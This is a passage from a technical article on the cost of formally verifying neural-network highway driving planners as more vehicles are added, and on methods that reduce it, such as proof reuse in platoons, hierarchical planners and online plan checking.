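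A safety margin reduces the risk that rounding errors affect the result. The property can require another manoeuvre to score at least 0.001 higher than FASTER, not just higher. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so for a small network with moderate scores, this margin should be well above the rounding error. PyRAT goes further and includes rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. If the car's computer uses a compressed version of the network with 8-bit numbers, that version needs its own verification, because its scores can differ from the original network's by much more.

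Verifiers also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, a new tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results, partly because of a late error in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even the winner had one incorrect result. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of the incorrect results were false proofs. But a false proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a count of zero is encouraging but doesn't show that a verifier is sound.

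Two competition benchmarks test for this more directly. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find, and SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas whose answers are known in advance. Users can run a similar test on their own network by raising the constant added to FASTER's score until FASTER has the highest score for some table in the region. If the verifier still reports a proof, either it has a bug or the property file has an error.

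Running a second verifier is another safeguard if it doesn't share code with the first. SuperSimple and CROWN-Reach both use auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's linear bounds, so an error there could affect all three in the same way. PyRAT or CORA would be a more independent check. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want verifiers to accompany each "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof that a separate program could check.

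## How the number of vehicles raises the cost of verification

Proving a property for four varied vehicles can take thousands of times as much work as proving it for one. Each extra vehicle adds more lane combinations, more possible row orders and more features for the verifier to split. When the analysis covers several seconds, each vehicle can also brake or change lane at many moments.

### Boxes, lanes and row orders

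In highway-env's default table, each vehicle has four continuous features, which are its position and velocity along and across the road. When one vehicle's features vary, halving the range of each feature once gives 2⁴ = 16 boxes. Four varying vehicles have 16 such features, so the same halving gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 boxes.

| Varied vehicles | Varied features | Boxes after halving each range once | Boxes after halving twice |
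|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |

Suppose a graphics processor bounds 50,000 boxes per second. It would take just over a second to bound 65,536 boxes and about a day to bound 4.3 billion. Bounding the boxes produced by a third halving with four vehicles would take almost 180 years.

These figures describe a uniform grid. Branch and bound stops splitting a box once it has a proof for that box, so the actual number of boxes is often much smaller. Fixing some features also reduces the number. The four-vehicle version of the FASTER property varies only 12 numbers, including the ego vehicle's speed. Halving each range once gives 4,096 boxes, compared with 8 for the version with one varied vehicle.

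On a three-lane road, four vehicles have 3⁴ = 81 possible lane assignments, and a fourth lane raises this to 256. The property can cover these assignments with one wide range for y or with a separate case for each. Separate cases fix y and leave three varied features per vehicle, so halving each range once gives 81 × 2¹² = 331,776 boxes. This is about five times the 65,536 boxes needed with a wide range for y, but each box is narrower and therefore easier to bound. The separate cases do not cover cars that are between lanes.

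For a plain network, the order of the rows adds cases too. Without sorting, four cars can fill four rows in 4! = 24 ways. A single region contains all 24 orders if every row has the same wide ranges, but each order needs its own region if each car has its own role, such as the car ahead or the car behind on the left. Sorting by distance reduces the number of orders, but when the distance ranges of two cars overlap, either car can come first.

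### What a varied feature does inside the network

Let input i lie within rᵢ of the middle of its range, and let wᵢ be its weight in a hidden unit of the first layer. The unit's weighted sum then lies within

|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |wₙ|rₙ

of its middle value. Each varied feature adds a term to this sum and so widens the range that reaches every unit in the layer, except those that give the feature a weight of zero.

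The FASTER property shows how large the effect can be. When only the lead car varies, the half-ranges of the three varied inputs add up to about 0.07. Varying the other three cars as well raises the total to 2.5, because they may be in any lane and up to 200 metres ahead, which gives their inputs much wider ranges. The following table applies these totals to a unit whose weights all have size 0.5 and whose middle value is 0.3, ignoring the constraints between inputs.

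| Varied vehicles | Sum of half-ranges | Range reaching the unit | Can the unit switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car only | 0.069 | 0.27 to 0.33 | No |
| Four cars, all with ranges as narrow as the lead car's | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.42 | No |
| Four cars, with the wide ranges for the other three | 2.53 | −0.96 to 1.56 | Yes |

The width of the ranges matters as much as the number of vehicles. With four cars and narrow ranges, the input to this unit is always positive. With the wide ranges, it can be positive or negative, and the straight line that bounds the ReLU from above is up to 0.6 too high.

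For a box-shaped region, the ranges in the first layer are exact, since each unit reaches its limits at corners of the box. The ranges become loose after that because, even with linear bounds, each unit that can switch between zero and positive adds an error, which later weights may enlarge. Splitting on these units multiplies the number of cases. Ten units have at most 1,024 combinations of zero and positive, while 100 have at most about 10³⁰.

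### Observed vehicles that stay fixed

An observed vehicle with fixed features has half-ranges of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum above. In each first-layer unit, its features contribute a constant that the verifier can add to the existing one. An empty row contributes zero. Neither increases the number of inputs that vary in the verification problem.

Adding rows to the input table for more vehicles requires little extra arithmetic. A plain network with 256 units in each of two hidden layers has 6,400 weights between a five-row table and the first layer, or 19,200 if the table has 15 rows. Both have another 65,536 weights between the hidden layers. The position of a fixed vehicle can still affect the run time, because the constant it adds may move a unit closer to switching or further away. A network trained with more rows will also have different weights.

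Attention networks are an exception because the weight on each vehicle depends on the ego vehicle's query and, through the softmax, on all the other vehicles. If the ego vehicle's speed varies, the weight on another vehicle varies too, even if that vehicle's state is fixed, so the verifier has to bound that weight as well.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the number of observed vehicles for one planning network. Ladner and colleagues list no scored benchmark in which a planner observes several vehicles, and the cruise-control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues report has a single lead car. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, the first attempt to verify a highway network covers two cars, the ego vehicle and one in front. A direct test would take one network with 15 input rows for vehicles, vary the same lead car each time, and fill different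 numbers of the remaining rows with fixed cars.

The nearest experiment varied the number of laser beams on a car instead of the number of vehicles. *Case Study* (2019) verified neural controllers for a small racing car that uses the beams to measure its distance from the walls. A beam might reach one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and the analysis has to follow each possibility separately. Some setups with smaller networks took longer to verify than those with larger ones because they had more possibilities to follow. Analyzing the network took only about 10% of the total verification time.

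When a closed-loop analysis includes a table of vehicles ordered by distance, uncertainty about the positions of two cars that are almost equally far away can make either one the nearer. The analysis must then follow two tables with different row orders. This can happen even if both cars' starting positions are known exactly. A vehicle that adds almost no computation to a query about a single decision can therefore add a lot to an analysis that covers several seconds.

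### What NP-completeness says about run times

*Reluplex* (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method can find one, or show that none exists, in reasonable time for every network.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

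1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The result is 1 if any part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The verifier can then check whether some input makes every clause equal to 1, with extra units to rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast at solving these logical formulas, which computer scientists consider very unlikely. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses the same idea, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables, half of which have a solution.

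The worst-case cost of verification depends on how many inputs vary. A ReLU network divides its input region into pieces and is linear on each, so a verifier could check every piece. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the maximum number of pieces at roughly n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of units per hidden layer, ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer, and d is the number of inputs. Fixed inputs don't count towards d because they only change constants.

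A single layer of 256 units can cut a region into at most 2.8 million pieces when three inputs vary, and at most about 10²⁰ when 12 vary. A second hidden layer can divide these pieces further. Froese and colleagues proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, checking the pieces one by one is close to the best that any method can guarantee for all networks. The hypothesis is an unproved but widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

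A network with few inputs can also be hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is still NP-complete with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units per hidden layer, provided the network can have any number of layers. The proof encodes a list of true and false values as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The network's layers then decode the digits one after another. A planner with two hidden layers has too few layers for a long calculation of this kind.

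These results describe the hardest networks of each size, so they don't predict how long a particular run will take. Training doesn't normally produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle. If SLOWER scores far above FASTER throughout the region, a loose bound may prove the property at once, even with four varied vehicles. If the network is unsafe over a large part of the region, a quick search will probably find a counterexample. Verification is difficult when the property is only just true, or when the counterexamples occupy a tiny part of the region.

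Measured verification times are just as irregular. One of the highway predictors that Cheng and colleagues verified took about 20 times as long as a slightly larger one. The only reliable way to learn how long a planner takes to verify when one more vehicle is allowed to vary is to run the verifier on that case.

### More seconds, more sequences

A single-decision query covers one moment, so what the other cars do next doesn't matter, but it does matter when a query covers several seconds. If each car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate each second, then over five seconds one car has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of actions, and four cars together have about 3.5 billion.

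When the planner's output is a manoeuvre, its choices add further branches. *Verisig* (2018) analysed a quadrotor whose network picks from a fixed set of commands over 30 steps, so the number of paths could grow exponentially with the number of steps. This choice between commands, rather than the larger number of state variables, made the quadrotor harder to verify than the paper's other control example.

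Verification time can grow roughly in proportion to the number of control steps analysed together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) studied a braking system with a camera-based controller that acts ten times a second. Analysing one control step at a time took about 125 hours on a graphics processor, and analysing three steps together took 374 hours. The longer analysis was more precise, so the number of states with a safety guarantee rose from 390 to 5,739. However, the system had only two state dimensions, and according to the paper, the time could grow exponentially with more. Each additional car on a highway adds at least two dimensions, its position and its speed.

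### Model checking a highway planner

Verifying a planner with additional vehicles takes a lot more computation, even when the planner isn't a neural network. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024) studied a highway planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing for production cars. They used the model checker nuXmv, a program that tries to determine whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. They automatically translated over 1,000 lines of the planner's ordinary C++ code, containing the logic for moving to the faster lane, and connected the translation to a model of the surrounding traffic.

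The model has three straight lanes and advances one second at a time. At each step, every car except the self-driving one can have any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², and it may start or abandon a lane change. Four such cars have 15⁴ = 50,625 possible combinations of accelerations in one second. nuXmv represents large sets of states as formulas and passes these to a solver instead of trying the combinations one by one.

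The other cars may drive very aggressively, as long as the ego vehicle can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The property to verify is that the ego vehicle never runs into a car in front of it.

König and colleagues used both bounded and unbounded checking. Bounded checking looks for a crash within a limited number of steps, so it can find a fault but can't prove that there is none. Unbounded checking can do both.

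| Other cars | Bounded: average time | Bounded: finished runs | Unbounded: average time | Unbounded: finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to about 1 min | More than 50 | 30 s | 6 |
| 2 | Up to about 1 min | More than 30 | About 1–7 h | More than 50 |
| 3 | Up to about 2 min | About 10 | 16.6 h | 2 |
| 4 | Up to about 2 min | About 10 | 5.7 days | 1 |
| 5 | Up to about 5 min | About 10 | – | – |
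| 10 | 19.6 min | 2 | – | – |

The unbounded times rise steeply as cars are added, but not by a constant factor. A second car multiplies the time by 120 to 840, a third by 2 to 17, and a fourth by about 8. Only one run with four cars finished, which is too little data to extrapolate to five.

The averages also leave out runs that never finished. Unbounded runs with three or four cars often went on for days or weeks before the team stopped them, especially with earlier versions of the traffic model. Typical run times are therefore longer than the averages in the table. Many of the other figures are the team's estimates. The planner and the traffic model also changed during the study, and even a small change to either could double or triple the run time.

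Every timed run used a planner that was expected to crash, so the table shows how long it took to find a counterexample, not how long it would take to prove the production planner safe. The team did prove that a simplified planner of about 100 lines was safe, after correcting its faults.

Bounded checking can handle ten cars, probably because the crashes involve only a few of them. Once the solver has found a dangerous pattern for those few, it can place the rest almost anywhere. Unbounded checking is harder because its methods also look for a proof that covers every reachable state.

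The team judged these times against the needs of software development. A check on every code change should take at most about 2 minutes, and an overnight check at most about 4 hours. Before a release, five days or more may be acceptable. Bounded checks with up to four cars meet the 2-minute limit, while unbounded checks with three or four cars are practical only before a release.

König and colleagues don't expect their method to work on most AI-based planners at present. They could in principle feed it a deep network written in C++, but consider this infeasible because of run time and numerical instability. Their figures therefore show how much computation it takes to model traffic around a conventional planner. A neural planner would require further computation to analyse the network.

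### How many vehicles are enough?

In the runs König and colleagues report, using more than two other cars revealed no new faults. They were still discussing how many cars would be enough to represent every relevant situation on a straight three-lane highway, and four or five were among the highest estimates.

This is weaker evidence for a small number than it seems. nuXmv keeps returning essentially the same counterexample until the developers fix the fault behind it, so a fault that needs two cars can hide another that needs four. The planner also tracks up to six cars, the nearest ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. No finished unbounded run had more than four cars, so none filled all six places.

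Both faults the team describes came from cars the planner wasn't tracking. In "lead vehicle occlusion", a car ahead starts to leave the ego vehicle's lane while another car, further ahead, brakes hard. The planner tracks only the nearest car in front. That car is pulling away, so the planner accelerates and the ego vehicle hits the braking car. The crash requires two other cars and unfolds over seven snapshots, with the wrong decision in the sixth.

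In "double merge", the ego vehicle decides to move into the middle lane, which appears to be free, and waits two seconds before it starts. Meanwhile, a car from the far lane begins moving into the same space. The planner only checks the neighbouring lane, so the two cars collide. One other car is enough to cause this crash. König and colleagues suggest letting the planner cancel a lane change more flexibly, or having it also track cars entering the neighbouring lane. They replayed both crashes with the full driving software, which confirmed that the faults weren't just errors in the model.

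A single-decision query on a planning network would miss faults like these if the dangerous car had no row in the table. To find them, the analysis has to include the movements of at least one car that the network doesn't observe, and varying more of the observed vehicles wouldn't help. For a network that observes four vehicles, the modelled road needs at least five other cars, unless the rules for choosing rows can leave out a dangerous car when there are fewer.

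Tracking more cars ahead doesn't remove the first fault either. König and colleagues argue that a planner tracking n lead vehicles can always encounter a row of n + 1 cars in which the furthest is stationary. When the n cars in between leave the lane, the planner detects the stationary one too late. König and colleagues propose keeping enough distance to stop even in the worst case.

In the RSS example, the ego vehicle follows another car at the required gap of 102.75 metres, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The lead car, which is 5 metres long, clears the lane 20 metres before a stationary lorry, leaving the ego vehicle 127.75 metres from the lorry. The ego vehicle needs 142.5 metres to stop if it holds its speed during its one-second reaction time, and 159 metres if it accelerates. It crashes in both cases, although it kept the required distance from the lead car.

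The argument assumes that speeds are unlimited or that braking is limited. If the ego vehicle's top speed and minimum braking are both known, only obstacles within its longest stopping distance matter. At 30 m/s that distance is 159 metres, and a lane that long holds at most 31 cars of 5 metres each. A sufficient number of vehicles therefore exists in principle, but it is far larger than the four in highway-env's default table.

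### Covering situations instead of every state

When an exhaustive analysis would take too much computation, developers can choose a list of traffic situations and test the planner in each one. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) used a model checker to generate the situations and the CARLA simulator to run them. Coverage is the share of the listed situations that occurred in the simulator.

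Goyal and colleagues define each scenario by how two other cars move around the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle occupies the middle cell of a three-by-three grid, so each of the other cars can be in any of eight cells. Two cars have 8² = 64 arrangements, and a scenario consists of one arrangement followed by another, which gives 64² = 4,096 scenarios. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of these, partly by leaving out symmetrical cases. A third car would raise the full number to 262,144 and a fourth to 16.8 million, so coverage criteria also become harder to satisfy as the number of vehicles grows.

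For each scenario, the model checker searched for a sequence of movements that would produce it without a collision. It found one within 1,000 seconds for all but two scenarios, which took no more than 1,300 seconds. The team then ran each scenario in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, for 1,728 simulations per driving system. They tested four AI driving systems, all of which use cameras and three of which also use laser sensors. Each simulation takes 5 to 10 minutes, so testing one system takes 6 to 12 days on a single computer.

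| Driving system | Scenarios covered, out of 144 | Covered scenarios with a crash | Simulations with a crash, out of 1,728 | Simulations that missed the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 32 | 253 | 229 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 24 | 228 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 1 | 19 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 5 | 222 | 743 |

The crash counts include only collisions with a car in front. TCP has the fewest crashes, partly because it often stopped when another car approached in the next lane. It reached its destination in fewer than half of the simulations.

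Coverage stayed well below 144 because the simulated cars didn't move as the model assumed. The model limited braking to 4.6 m/s², for example, while some cars in CARLA braked at 15 m/s². The driving systems' speeds also fluctuated, so the other cars sometimes missed the cells they were supposed to reach.

This method can test a complete driving system that no model checker could analyse, and it found many crashes. But each simulation tests only one of the infinitely many ways a situation could unfold. In one scenario, two cars cut in ahead of Interfuser from opposite sides. Interfuser crashed into one of them on a rainy night but not in the other three kinds of weather. If it had been tested only in those three, the scenario would have been recorded as covered, with no crash.

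## Covering more vehicles at lower cost

Verifying a planning network takes more computation as vehicles are added, because a proof has to cover every combination of their positions and speeds. Developers can avoid checking many of these combinations in four ways, each of which adds an assumption.

| Approach | Work it avoids | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Check each vehicle separately | Combinations of vehicles | A safe response to one vehicle is also safe for the others |
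| Reuse a proof | Repeating the analysis for matching cases | The cases really do match |
| Simplify the planner | Splitting inside the network | The simpler planner still drives well |
| Check while driving | Situations the car never meets | The check finishes in time and a safe fallback is ready |

### Checking each vehicle separately

Under RSS, each vehicle ahead places a limit on the self-driving car's acceleration. Obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them, because braking harder than a limit requires never breaks it. In a single lane, a developer can therefore prove safety against one vehicle ahead and apply the result to each of the others.

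Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, verified a highway system with any number of cruise-controlled cars. The Krell Institute's *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway* describes this as the first mechanised verification of its kind and credits modular methods. In the model, according to Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control* simulation page, a car slows down if it isn't safely behind the car ahead and speeds up as soon as it is.

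A safety proof for two cars can cover a line of any number of cars in one lane. Suppose the proof shows that the follower never hits the leader, provided the leader slows only by braking and not by crashing. If cars in a line of 50 ever collided, there would be a first collision. No car would have crashed before then, so the car in front would have slowed only by braking. The two-car proof rules out that first collision, so no collision can happen.

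The guarantee requires every car to follow the rule. On an ordinary road, the developer controls only the ego vehicle, and the car ahead may hit something and stop abruptly. The rule is also hand-written, so a developer who wants the same guarantee for a planning network still has to prove that the network obeys the rule.

The network still reads the whole table, so a query about the car in row 1 must let the cars in the other rows vary too. The conditions are simpler for the developer to write, but the verifier still has to handle almost as many varying inputs as before.

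A planner that considered one other vehicle at a time would reduce the verification work much more. A small network could read the ego vehicle's speed and the other vehicle's four features, then return the highest acceleration that vehicle permits. The car would run the network once for each vehicle and use the lowest result. A single query with five varying inputs would cover any number of vehicles. Halving each range twice gives 1,024 boxes, compared with about 17 billion for a network that reads four varied vehicles at once. But this planner could only follow and brake, and could not judge whether the gap between two cars in the next lane is large enough to enter.

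### When two vehicles leave no way out

Separate proofs that the ego vehicle can avoid each of the other vehicles may not prove that it can avoid all of them at once, if the proofs rely on different manoeuvres. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s in the right lane of a two-lane road, with a guaranteed braking rate of 4 m/s². A lorry is stationary 65 metres ahead, and a car is level with the ego vehicle in the left lane, also travelling at 30 m/s. A lane change takes two seconds.

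| Other vehicles | Change to the left lane | Stay in lane and brake |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry only | Safe | Hits the lorry at 19 m/s |
| Car alongside only | Hits the car | Safe |
| Both | Hits the car | Hits the lorry at 19 m/s |

Braking first and then moving over behind the car doesn't work either. The ego vehicle needs 1.6 seconds to drop back one car length, and by then the lorry is less than a second away.

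The ego vehicle has a safe action when the lorry or the car alongside is considered alone, so two separate proofs would both succeed. To prevent the conflict, the developer can require every proof to use the same response, such as braking in the current lane. The ego vehicle would then have to start braking at least 112.5 metres before the lorry, whether or not a car was alongside. It couldn't drive closer and rely on changing lanes, even if the next lane were empty.

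### Sorting rows and ignoring their order

Sorting by distance leaves a plain network with fewer row orders to verify, but the car ahead can still appear in any row. Fixed places fix this by reserving one row for the nearest car ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, another for the nearest car ahead on the left, and so on. But a car that drifts across a lane marking then jumps from one row to another, which can change the manoeuvre abruptly. The second car ahead also has no row, which is why the production planner König and colleagues studied missed a braking car.

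Attention networks ignore order altogether, and so does a simpler design called Deep Sets. It applies the same small network φ to every vehicle, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second network g:

output = g(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

One proof therefore covers every row order. If both networks use ReLU units, the whole function is still piecewise linear, unlike one with softmax attention, so more verifiers can handle it. But the number of varying features stays the same, and the verifier still has to split them.

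Order-independence doesn't guarantee better behaviour. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) compares three network designs on a team of four wheeled robots driving past obstacles. The smallest distance to an obstacle was 0.11 metres with a plain network, 0.09 with Deep Sets and 0.27 with a graph network, which represents the relations between neighbours explicitly. The comparison doesn't include verification times.

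Symmetry can also reduce the work of verifying different parts of a route. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) verified single vehicles following routes with hundreds of waypoints among fixed obstacles. Two straight segments of equal length differ only by a shift and a rotation, so the tool analyses one and reuses the result for the other. If the shared result is too coarse to prove safety, the tool separates the segments again. This made verification up to 20 times faster than with the standard tools DryVR and Flow\*. In some scenarios, Flow\* alone had not finished after two hours, while SceneChecker, using Flow\* as its engine, finished in as little as 12 minutes.

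The user has to supply the symmetries, and SceneChecker doesn't check them, so a mistake in them would invalidate the proof. On a highway, for example, a network that has learned to overtake on the left won't treat the left and right lanes as mirror images. Even a shift along the road can't be assumed to be a symmetry in highway-env, because the ego row contains an absolute position until that value reaches its limit.

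### Transferring a proof from a small platoon

The largest reported savings come from platoons, or lines of cars that follow one another. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to prove string stability for platoons that mix self-driving and human-driven cars. String stability means that a disturbance, such as one driver tapping the brakes, doesn't grow as it travels back through the line.

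Their proof gives each car i a function Vᵢ that measures how far the car is from its intended spacing and speed. Zero means no deviation. When each car responds only to the car ahead, j, the condition for one time step is:

new Vᵢ ≤ γᵢᵢVᵢ + γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|d|

Here d is an outside disturbance, ψ limits its effect, and the two γ weights must add up to less than 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.4 and there is no disturbance. If no car has a V above 10, then no car has a V above 9 after one step, or above 3.5 after ten. The number of cars doesn't appear in this calculation, and each condition involves only one car and its neighbour. The verifier can therefore answer many small queries instead of one about the whole line.

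Both the controller and the functions Vᵢ are neural networks. Training alternates with verification, and each counterexample is added to the training data with 20 slightly altered copies. The process ends when the verifier finds no counterexamples. A learned model only approximates the cars' true motion, so the conditions include a margin for its error.

If all the followers are alike, developers can train and verify a few of them and reuse the result for the rest. In 2026, Zhou, Wu and Yang applied the same idea to a stronger property that includes collision avoidance. They gave each car a second function, called a barrier function, that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The verifier checks a condition that keeps this function from falling below zero.

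| Property | Cars | Training and verifying from scratch | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| String stability | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| String stability | 50 | Timed out after 4 hours | 1,108 s |
| Reaching the goal without collision | 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
| Reaching the goal without collision | 6 | 7,207 s | – |
| Reaching the goal without collision | 30 | Timed out | 2,223 s |
| Reaching the goal without collision | 300 | Timed out | 2,223 s |

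For 50 cars, reuse was at least 13 times faster. Verification took only about 47 of the 1,108 seconds, and training took almost all the rest. Training time also explains why reuse cut the total for 10 cars by only 38%, even though it cut verification from 138 to 41 seconds.

The 2025 method can also extend verification to cars that join an existing platoon. When five cars joined five verified ones, Zhou and colleagues cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds and total time from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds. The method requires that the existing cars' behaviour not depend on the new ones. This condition holds when cars join the back of a line in which each car responds only to those ahead, but not when a car cuts in.

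String stability matters for safety but doesn't prevent a crash on its own, because the first two cars can collide before any disturbance travels further. In one simulated test, the original controller amplified a speed disturbance between neighbouring cars by a factor of up to 4.6, while the verified controller kept the factor just below 1. The 2026 work deals with collisions directly, but its speed-tracking error is about 12% larger than the original controller's.

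As stated, the reuse theorem in both papers doesn't quite cover these results. It requires pairing each car in the new platoon with a different car in the verified one, which is impossible when the new platoon has 300 cars and the verified one has three. The transfer can still be sound if all followers share the same controller, motion model, functions and weights, because one condition about neighbouring cars then holds everywhere in the line. Anyone who reuses a proof this way should check that stronger condition.

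Cars also differ in practice. For string stability, the 2025 paper shows that a proof at the extreme values of the cars' parameters can cover all the values in between. This requires each V to be convex (bowl-shaped) and the cars' motion to depend linearly on the parameters. Three uncertain parameters, each within an interval, give eight combinations of extreme values to verify.

### Why free traffic is harder than a platoon

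In a platoon, the fiftieth car, like the tenth, follows one car, runs a known controller and stays in its lane. Adding it repeats a situation that the verifier has already analysed.

In free traffic, an additional car usually creates a new situation. It can arrive alongside just as the ego vehicle needs the next lane, as in the example with the lorry. Neighbours change when cars overtake or cut in, and the neighbouring cars don't use the ego vehicle's controller. Zhou, Wu and Yang allow neighbours to change as vehicles move, but reuse still requires the surroundings to match those in the verified system in every state.

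Each car in a platoon can have its own small controller, but a highway planning network may take the whole table of vehicles as input, so a proof about one other car doesn't carry over to a table with four. The platoon results are therefore good evidence for automated convoys, but for a single automated car in human traffic they apply at most to following the car ahead.

### Smaller networks and training for verification

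Changing the planner can reduce the work of verification for any number of vehicles. The simplest change is to use a smaller network, which has fewer units that might need splitting. But a network that is too small may drive badly, and a small copy of a large network needs its own proof because it won't match the original exactly.

Training can also make a network easier to verify without shrinking it. For example, the small network y = 2.8 − h₁ − h₂ from the section on verifiers has a true minimum of 0.8 but a linear bound of −0.2, so the first attempt at a proof fails. If training raised the constant from 2.8 to 3.1, the bound would be 0.1 and the proof would succeed without splitting. The network would still make the same decision at every point in the region, since y was already positive everywhere.

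Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, build verification into training. After each update, they use the linear-bound method CROWN to enclose the states the vehicle can reach over the next steps. The training objective penalises enclosures that overlap an obstacle, miss the goal or have a large volume. In one experiment, two controllers of the same kind, trained with low and high penalties on volume, drove almost identically, but the one with the high penalty had much tighter enclosures.

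The penalties don't guarantee a safe network. Training can favour a controller that reaches the goal sooner despite a small overlap with an obstacle, so the network still needs verification afterwards. Penalising volume can also be misleading, because a box 10 metres long and 1 centimetre wide has a smaller area than a 1-metre square, even though it extends ten times as far. Chaudhury and colleagues tested their method on a simple wheeled vehicle and a quadrotor among fixed obstacles. With moving cars, the enclosures would also have to account for every way those cars might move, and training would have to recompute them at each update.

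### A separate network for each situation

Some decisions are hard for a single network because a small change in the situation can require a sudden change of behaviour. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic should either go before the oncoming car or wait. Starting a little further back can change which of these is right, and anything in between is dangerous.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner*, show why a network that outputs an acceleration works poorly here. Common types of network are continuous, so a tiny change in the input can't make the output jump. If the car goes ahead when it starts at one point and waits when it starts at another, some starting point between them must produce an intermediate path, and the car may then reach the crossing at the same time as the oncoming vehicle. A network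 that approximates the jump with a very steep change in output avoids most of these cases, but the steepness makes reachable sets grow quickly and verification harder.

In the left-turn experiment, the ego vehicle started about 60 metres before the intersection, at 10.5 m/s. The starting position varied by only 10 centimetres. Simulating 100 starts was not enough to determine whether the single network was safe, and denser sampling, with up to a million starts, revealed some that were unsafe.

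The hierarchical planner replaces the single network with several. A behaviour network selects a behaviour, such as proceeding, yielding or stopping, and a separate motion network for that behaviour sets the acceleration. When the verifier can't determine which behaviour will be selected, it follows every possible one and checks each for a collision. The vehicle's possible paths then form separate branches around the danger zone instead of one wide band across it.

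Liu and colleagues proved the hierarchical planner safe for left turns and for merging in front of or behind a lorry. In the merging case, the hierarchical planner and the single network started from the same states, but the analysis of the single network failed because the analysis's approximation error grew too large. The left-turn comparison is less direct because the planners' starting positions differed by about 4 metres.

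Both cases involve only one other vehicle, and the lorry keeps a constant speed. Adding vehicles gives the ego vehicle more possible behaviours. With two oncoming cars, for example, it can go before both, between them or after both, or stop at the light. Frequent switching between behaviours also enlarges the reachable set, because the verifier has to account for every possible switch. In their merging example, Liu and colleagues let the behaviour network select a behaviour only once.

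A highway-env planner already has one advantage of this design. It selects the manoeuvre with the highest score, so its behaviour can change abruptly even though the scores are continuous. The argument against single networks applies more directly to planners that output throttle and steering, such as the one Wan and colleagues trained. Other verification methods could also divide the work between networks. Chaudhury and colleagues mention training different controllers for different parts of the starting set when one controller can't meet the requirement everywhere.

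### Checking the current situation while driving

A car can check each plan before carrying it out, instead of the planner being proved safe for all traffic in advance. The check needs to consider only the vehicles present, at their measured positions and speeds. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) describes a check that predicts all the places each road user could occupy over the next 1.7 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds. The plan passes if the car's path avoids all of these areas.

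Here, checking each vehicle separately gives the same result as checking them all together, because the plan is already fixed and doesn't have to be chosen to suit every vehicle at once. A path that avoids each vehicle's area avoids them all, and the checks can run in parallel.

The method uses three models of what another road user might do, and starts with the cheapest:

1. The road user can change its speed instantly, up to a maximum. At 14 m/s, a car could be anywhere within 24 metres of its starting point after 1.7 seconds, plus the space its own body takes up.
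2. Its acceleration is limited, which makes the area smaller.
3. It follows its lane, which removes the places it could reach only by leaving the road or breaking traffic rules.

If the first area doesn't touch the ego vehicle's path, the check for that road user is finished. Otherwise the program calculates the area for the next model and keeps only the places that all the models so far allow. It can stop at any time with a valid, if cautious, answer. One step later, the program can reuse 16 of the 17 predicted areas, because new measurements can only rule out places, and it calculates only the last one afresh. If time remains, it refines the areas further for later checks.

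| Traffic situation | Other vehicles | Time | Speed-up over calculating all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at an intersection | 3 | 12 ms | 7.9 times |
| Lane change on a highway | 2 | 3 ms | 47.4 times |

At the intersection, the model that needs the least computation was enough for two vehicles, and their checks became about 30 times faster. The third vehicle needed all three models, and its check became only 3.4 times faster. Gruber and Althoff measured these times on a single processor thread and stopped the program as soon as it had verified the plan.

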